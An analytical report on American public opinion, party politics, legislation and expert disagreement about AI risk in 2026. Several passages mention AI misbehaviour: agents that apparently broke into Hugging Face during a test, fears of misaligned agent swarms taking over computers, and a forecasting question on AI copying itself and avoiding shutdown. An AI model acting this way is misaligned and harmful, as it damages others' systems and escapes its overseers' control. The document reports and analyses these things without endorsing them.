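The table lists the main 2026 polls by date. It includes two questions about speed, one from YouGov (2026) and one from an AP-NORC poll in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). "Gap" is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one.

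| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | View | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 Feb to 20 March | 1,330 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| YouGov | 18 Feb to 1 March | 2,177 adults | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | | | |
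| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | | | |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July | 1,320 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| YouGov | 25 to 27 July | 1,559 adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| YouGov | 18 to 21 Sept | Adults | AI's risks are "very serious" | | 53% | 29% | 24 |
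| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sept | Adults | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | | | |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sept | Adults | AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards | 86% | | | |
| Scripps News (AP-NORC) | Released 8 Oct | Adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% | | | |

The smallest gap between the parties, 9 points, is on whether "a technology" will end the human race. On the questions that name AI, the parties are closest on whether it is advancing too quickly and furthest apart on how serious its risks are and what the government has done. A Republican who thinks AI is moving too quickly may be thinking of jobs or children rather than catastrophe.

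### Slow it down, but don't stop it

Most Americans want something between acceleration and a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. That 30% chose a conditional pause, the sixth rung on the ladder of policies, and Dario Amodei calls such a pause infeasible.

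Independent safety standards had 86% support even if they slowed development, with only 9% opposed. That result is stronger than the 91% who called "guardrails" important, because the question mentioned a drawback and "guardrails" could mean almost anything. But respondents did not have to choose who would write the standards or whether the government could block a release. Support usually falls when a general principle becomes a specific law with named opponents.

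Most voters also don't rank AI among their main concerns. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named it as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. People may doubt their own answers, think that their vote can't affect the danger, or put more immediate problems first, as they do with many distant risks.

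In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy. When voters care little about an issue and connect it with no party, politicians can choose a position without betraying their supporters, some of whom may then adopt it because their party has. The gaps in the table could therefore widen quickly if party leaders took opposite sides.

### What polls can show about an incident

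Measuring whether an incident changed people's minds requires polls from before and after it that ask the same question, preferably of the same people. The two Annenberg surveys come close to this, because 1,241 people answered both. The first ended on 20 March, three weeks before the firebombing of 10 April, and the second began in June.

The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points between the two surveys (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2). The firebombing therefore did not lead to any large, lasting drop in support for regulation. It might still have caused a small drop that other news cancelled out, or a larger one that had faded by June. Annenberg did find a big rise in opposition to a local data centre, from 49% to 61%. Opposition rose at least as much among Republicans (39% to 54%) as among Democrats (57% to 69%), so the gap between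 the parties narrowed slightly.

The second survey is also a good baseline for later incidents because it ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face. If Annenberg asked the same people again, it could see who had changed their minds since then, but it could not easily separate the effects of the break-in from those of Coxon's resignation seven weeks later.

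In a September poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, when Quinnipiac published *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The break-in, two attacks near Altman's home and a resignation that drew over 100 million views, all between the two polls, apparently did not change that expectation. But the question was about daily life, and a person can become more afraid of rogue agents while still finding a chatbot useful at work.

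The two polls on speed had similar results. In late July, 63% told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, and in October, a month after Coxon resigned, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The pollsters used different samples and slightly different wording, so this is weaker evidence than a repeated question. But it suggests that most of the public already agreed with Coxon's warning when they heard it. If so, the warning may have changed what politicians thought they could say more than what voters believed.

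An unchanged overall figure can hide a growing split between the parties. If concern rises from 50% to 60% among Democrats and falls from 50% to 40% among an equal number of Republicans, the combined figure stays at 50%. The split is visible only if pollsters publish party figures for both dates. Even then, the changes may have begun before the incident, as liberals' growing concern about extinction probably did.

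### State legislators before ChatGPT

Politicians had their own reasons to agree or disagree about AI before most voters had thought about it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied state legislatures from 2019 to 2022, when both parties often voted for the same AI laws. They invited 7,355 legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied (about 2%). They also used votes, hearings and testimony to study four episodes in which states passed AI laws.

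In the survey, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy to address, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose "major concern". The parties differed more on how to oversee AI. Formal government regulation was preferred by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, while most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

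These figures are weaker evidence than the case studies because only 2% of legislators responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample resembled the full population in several respects, but 65% of it was Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a 15-point difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the parties agree.

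Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can turn a new issue into a party fight:

- **The problem.** Members of both parties voted for transparency and privacy, but split when the stated problem was racial bias.
- **The policy tool.** Republicans accepted a duty to inform people more readily than reporting requirements or new agencies.
- **The participants.** A fight between business groups and civil rights groups divided legislators, while academic witnesses often did not.
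- **The policy area.** A bill could inherit an old quarrel from the field it belonged to, such as policing or insurance.

Idaho shows how a sponsor could avoid them. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican legislator, proposed a law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free from bias. Opponents denied that such bias existed, so Chaney dropped the requirement and argued that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the new version unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers had helped to draft it because the software threatened their business. Industries that a technology threatens can thus win Republican support for regulation.

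In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, although the amendment had no means of enforcement.

Colorado's two cases are worth comparing because they came only a year apart. A 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing set 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups against ten insurance associations and others. No academic testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022 the legislature restricted facial recognition in schools and police forces. Six academics supported that bill, the police chiefs' association also wanted a pause on new purchases, and some Republicans voted for it. Its sponsors had made it partly an education bill,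 which helped keep it out of the usual argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", choosing the policy area where a proposal will meet least resistance.

They think early agreement eroded because AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, developers organised their lobbying better, and legislators moved from easy measures to stricter ones. Some of the agreement had been shallow from the start. A Democrat could support a duty to notify job applicants as a first step towards stronger rules, while a Republican could support it as a way to avoid them.

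The survey took place only once, so it cannot show this erosion. The evidence for it comes from the Illinois and Colorado cases and from later national events. But the Colorado cases point the opposite way, because the second vote was more bipartisan than the first. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, which leaves out any that failed because of party conflict.

None of the four laws concerned catastrophe, but the triggers help explain the reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face. Escaping AI agents were a new problem that neither party was identified with, so Ted Cruz and Chris Murphy could both sound alarmed. The theory predicts that they would disagree once someone proposed a licensing agency, because the proposal would revive an old argument about the size of government.

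### The White House against Anthropic

Party leaders can also make an issue partisan by identifying a company with the other side. On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people facing AI to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are usually clothes on a chair, but Clark argued that AI systems are real creatures, which people have grown rather than designed and do not fully understand. He was optimistic about what AI could do, but thought people would solve its problems only if they admitted their fear.

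David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied the next day that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. A week later, Amodei published a statement listing policies on which Anthropic agreed with the administration. He also pointed out that the California transparency law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

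That exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups under that law, though not to every complaint about state regulation. The president's adviser also treated Clark's claim about technology as a move against the administration. Whoever was right, a Republican who repeated the claim afterwards risked appearing to side with a company the White House opposed.

Relations worsened in early 2026, when Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the government use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Even so, the Harris poll that found a 12-point partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation found only a 1-point gap in Anthropic's. Voters' views of the company did not simply follow the president's, perhaps because many had never heard of the dispute. Harris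 included Anthropic for the first time that year, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

### Disagreements inside the parties

Not all Republican politicians followed the president either. In 2025 Cruz championed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, arguing that differing state rules would slow American companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, moved to strike the ban from the bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. The margin exaggerates the agreement, since even Cruz voted for removal once defeat was certain. Still, the ban failed because enough Republicans opposed it, some to protect children or musicians and others to protect the powers of the states. In December Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

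Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called for state rules on AI and opposed federal attempts to block them. Other Republicans wanted more than the right of states to act. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. This is mandatory testing, the fourth rung of the ladder, which Amodei did not propose until nine months later. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it was safe and had strong public support. Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden, also signed it.

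Bannon and Hawley have different reasons from many safety advocates. Bannon distrusts the technology executives around the president, and Hawley has long attacked large technology companies over their effects on children and jobs. Republicans can support strict rules for these reasons without sounding like effective altruists.

Democrats disagree mostly over how strict AI rules should be. California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, but eight Democratic members of Congress opposed it and the state's Democratic governor vetoed it. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the party, wants to ban superintelligence, while some Democrats want data centres and AI companies in their states.

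Voters are also divided within each party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 31% said about the right amount, and only 9% said too much. Accelerationists who want fewer rules have influence in the White House, but only a small part of the president's party shares their view. Republican voters are more divided over whether to add new rules than over whether to remove existing ones.

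### Money on both sides of both parties

Campaign money could still hurt politicians who support regulation, even when their voters favour it. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, and its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national policy in place of state laws. Its sister organisation is Build American AI, the group that offered influencers money for videos about Chinese AI.

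Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of cryptocurrency, and Brown lost. The advertisements were mostly about subjects other than cryptocurrency. Such a fund only has to convince politicians that they may lose their seats if they oppose its industry, so it doesn't have to persuade voters to like that industry. Leading the Future's first public target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress.

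Public First, the main opponent of Leading the Future, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million. That was much less than the roughly $125 million Leading the Future raised in 2025, but enough to show candidates that they would have financial support if the industry spent against them.

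Both networks have separate funds for Democrats and Republicans. They compete for influence inside both parties, especially in primaries, where relatively few voters take part and advertising can matter more. If AI were already an ordinary party issue, each network would save money by backing one party. Their spending divides each party on AI and may slow the parties' move to opposite sides.

It can also make the two camps more hostile. Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic now fund opposing campaigns, so a researcher who supports or opposes a testing rule may seem to be siding with one of the companies. The donors have commercial interests, but most voters who want safety standards have no connection with either company.

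### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale (2026). The firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

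*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes in the midterms outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the polls in which few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Democrats would probably have gained many seats even without the break-in or Coxon's warning.

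Transformer also judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring safety did well. This probably reassured politicians who had feared that regulating AI would end their careers, but it is weaker evidence that the safety groups' money won seats, because a group can have a perfect record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. To measure the money's effect, researchers would have to compare similar candidates in similar districts who did and did not receive it.

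Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely under the new majority. But the change may also make the subject more partisan. While Republicans controlled Congress, a Republican who wanted safeguards could work on them without giving the other party a victory. From January, Democrats will probably sponsor the main bills. Trump, who told foreign leaders in November that he opposed robust regulation, can veto them, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. Unless he changes his mind, supporters of a law will need Republicans such as Hawley to vote against their own president and persuade many colleagues to do the same.

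## Do AI experts divide into two camps?

Surveys of people who work in AI find that some expect catastrophe and others call that science fiction, but many agree with neither view. Committees in the new Congress will want to hear from AI experts, and the simplest hearing to arrange, with one witness from each side, would leave out this third group.

### What researchers think the odds are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, the same as in the group's 2022 survey, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. An estimate of 5% fits neither Marc Andreessen's view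 that existential risk is a "zombie idea" nor Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster.

These answers are now three years old. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper, put the same question to 241 language models and still compared their answers with those of the 2023 researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey on policy, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. We can't tell from this whether the 5% has changed, because a researcher might want to slow down for many reasons.

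Famous people's estimates are much further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 11 of them, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Even so, five of the 11 are between 10% and 30%, and two are close to 50%. Not all of the figures refer to extinction.

People may give different numbers even when they have the same information. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 6, while someone who counts every possible star would say 4 in 6. CSET recommends methods that report both kinds of figure, because most uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than chance.

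Experts are often unsure of their own estimates too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts about AI on many subjects. Disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation, and the rest came from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts.

Experts disagree about AI's risks partly because they disagree about how fast it will improve. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked its members how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of this happening by 2100 as 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, an expert who accepted both figures and thought rapid progress 20% likely should put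 the overall risk at 3.6%, while one who thought it 80% likely should put it at 8.4%. These two experts would disagree about the overall risk even though they agreed about the risk at each rate of progress.

The panel agreed more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 70%. Members of the public said 35%, although large shares of the public say in other polls that they are concerned about extinction.

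### Two clusters of beliefs

The best evidence for two camps comes from a survey by Field, who emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, a view Field calls AI as a "controllable tool". Those who thought advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe, which is the opposite view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

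| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
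| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

These are clusters of beliefs, and many people held beliefs from both. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% said the risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than the headlines suggest could consistently hold both views. Industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

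Most answers were not at the extremes either. If half the respondents had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, the standard deviation would have been 2, but for the nine statements it was between 1.03 and 1.32. Standard deviations like these could still come from two milder camps, one answering 2 and the other 4.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

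Reading about safety may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. The comparison is also fragile because only about 23% of respondents, or roughly 25 people, knew "scalable oversight" well. Some of them were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly linked to rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

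A randomised reading task could have separated cause from effect. Field gave each respondent one of four texts: an explanation of alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a general warning about technology by the programmer Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents were slightly more concerned afterwards, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are robust. It could equally mean that five minutes of reading is too little to change people's views, or that the study was too small to detect a change, since only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text.

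### A third side

Sorting experts into two camps by how much they fear catastrophe leaves out critics who focus on AI's present harms. Another account describes three sides, any two of which may ally against the third, depending on the question.

| Question | Accelerationists | Safety advocates | Present-harms critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be powerful enough to transform the world? | Yes | Yes | No |
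| Is extinction a serious risk? | No | Yes | No |
| Should governments restrict AI companies now? | No | Yes | Yes |

The Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 was about the second question. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it for different reasons. LeCun presented AI as a tool for solving society's problems and its dangers as engineering challenges. Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity in the near future and was more worried about disinformation and lost jobs. The two might well have opposed each other if the motion had been about regulating AI companies.

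One objection to the three-sided account is that it should sort positions rather than people. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, but the account names only three. None of the three describes Dario Amodei, who considers AI very dangerous but builds it. Even the debaters fit it poorly. LeCun has said that today's language models are not a path to human-level AI, so he would not give the accelerationists' answer to the first question. Bengio fears both the loss of control over AI and the power it could give to a few people. Mitchell has accepted that extinction is possible but considers it a lower priority.

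Surveys support this objection. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters to rate 18 dangers. Both groups considered existential catastrophes less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much more damaging. Someone who thinks this has a reason to work on both kinds of problem. The 120 experts may not be typical, since the researchers had contacted 8,000.

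The same mixture appears in a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how likely 24 risks were to have catastrophic results by 2030. With practical safeguards in place, they still gave five risks a probability above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities;
- weapons and cyberattacks;
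- environmental harm;
- inequality and unemployment;
- concentration of power.

Safety advocates usually emphasise the first two, while critics focused on present harms usually emphasise the other three. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe in the study, so its results provide little evidence about extinction.

### Where the public arguments diverge

People who discuss AI in public seem more divided than people who answer surveys. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed almost 500 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026. Guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and only 16 were neutral.

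Koçak and colleagues looked for the point where opposing arguments diverge. Two language models independently split each guest's statements into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and a third model settled the final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. Finally, they looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

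| Type of claim | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that perfect safety would require enormously complex software to run without bugs for a century or more.

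The podcast's host chooses his guests, so this near-even split is weak evidence of how many experts hold each view. The analysis also covers only the reasons people gave in public. Two people who both consider extinction unacceptable may disagree about how much risk is worth taking for new medicines and greater wealth, which is partly a question of values that a speaker may never raise. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later step of deciding where two arguments conflict.

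### Bringing opponents together

If experts mostly disagree about causes and forecasts, discussion and evidence should bring them closer. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 22 people, half sceptical about AI risk and half concerned. At the end, the concerned participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

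The size of that gap helps explain why discussion did not close it. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, while 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 830. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not, and few events before 2100 could provide that.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did part of what this question describes, but they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers.

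The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. When catastrophe was defined to include a collapse in population or well-being, the median sceptic put the chance at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become dangerous this century, before people had time to adapt.

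Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Past accuracy does not settle who is right about AI. In the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, superforecasters and subject experts differed widely about threats to humanity. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

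Opponents have made more progress when they looked for common ground than when they tried to agree on a probability. In November 2025 several "AI 2027" co-authors published a list of shared views with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society gradually. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed a strong version soon. They also supported transparency, audits and governments that can keep track of the industry. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI would arrive.

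That month Harvard's Berkman Klein Center held *AI Triad*, a discussion between all three sides. Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute represented the accelerationists, Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund the "safetyists", and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute the sceptics. The organisers gave present-harms critics an equal place and asked the speakers where their goals might align. But speakers invited to represent a camp have less reason to mention doubts about it.

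### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the odds

People with very different estimates of extinction risk can support the same rule. Suppose a reporting rule would reduce the risk by a tenth. That would lower a 20% estimate by two percentage points and a 0.12% estimate by only 0.012 points, but with eight billion people alive, even the smaller reduction would save 960,000 lives on average. Both people could support the rule if it cost little. They would probably disagree about a pause, because the person with the lower estimate might expect more people to die because of delayed medical research than the pause would save.

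*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, eventually had 1,171 signatories. It gives no probability of catastrophe, and signatories gave different reasons for signing in their comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Laura Weidinger argued only that if AI will be as transformative as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. Stephanie Chan wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her.

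They could all sign the letter because it asks for the tools to pace development without saying when to use them. Deciding when to use them would be much harder without some agreement on the odds, since someone who puts them at 20% would probably want to slow down long before someone who puts them at 0.12%.

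## Do intermediate positions lose ground?

The employees who signed the July letter hold an intermediate position. They think serious AI risk is real but uncertain, and they want limits short of a ban. Such a position can lose ground if fewer people hold it, if people are penalised more for expressing it, or if it prevails in fewer decisions. Any of these can happen without the others. A party could have as many supporters of mandatory testing as before but punish those who say so, and an unpopular view can win a vote because it is the only compromise that two larger groups will accept.

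By late 2026, intermediate positions had more prominent supporters than in 2023 and had prevailed in more decisions. But holding them had also become more damaging, mainly for people who depended on the Trump administration's goodwill.

### Four positions short of a ban

Two large states have adopted the mildest of these positions, requiring companies to disclose what they are doing. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents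 to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act became milder before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, which Alex Bores co-sponsored, would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's. They dropped the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but gave companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state can block a release, so both laws belong on the third rung of the ladder.

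*Pacing the Frontier* goes further, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Its signatories argue that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it, so all of them may move faster than any of them thinks safe. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

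In his September essay, Amodei says he thinks the matter is urgent because he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He then wants democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and the United States to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

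In November, Amodei turned this plan into an outline for federal legislation. Official or licensed examiners would test frontier models, and the government could block the training or release of dangerous ones. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. This is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can check it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

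Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in "My techno-optimism", an essay he published in 2023, a month after Marc Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has mostly made life better, but he puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at about 10%. He would rather speed up inventions that mainly help defenders, such as air filters, faster vaccines and more secure software, than those that mainly help attackers, such as cheap tools for making viruses. He argues that this would make the world better able to withstand dangerous AI when it arrives.

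In January 2025 Buterin added two measures in case better defences were not enough. He would start with legal liability and, if that proved too weak, would want governments to be able to cut worldwide available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. His position therefore starts near the second rung of the ladder, with something like the sixth as a fallback.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will soon advance too fast for ordinary institutions to handle. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to change how they work. They argue that the last step takes decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Slow adoption would give society time to correct its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the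 control of superintelligence a speculative problem and prefer measures that help in many possible futures, such as incident reporting and better defences against hacking. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power.

The break-in at Hugging Face challenges this view because OpenAI's agents did harm during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the remedies, better isolation and monitoring, were normal.

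People who hold these four positions agree much more about policy than about the danger. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it helps build its own successors, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to take decades. News reports may define the middle differently. eNCA's who's who describes a "cautious middle" of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which do not want to end up on the wrong side of a political fight, but does not include Amodei in this group.

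### Who holds these views

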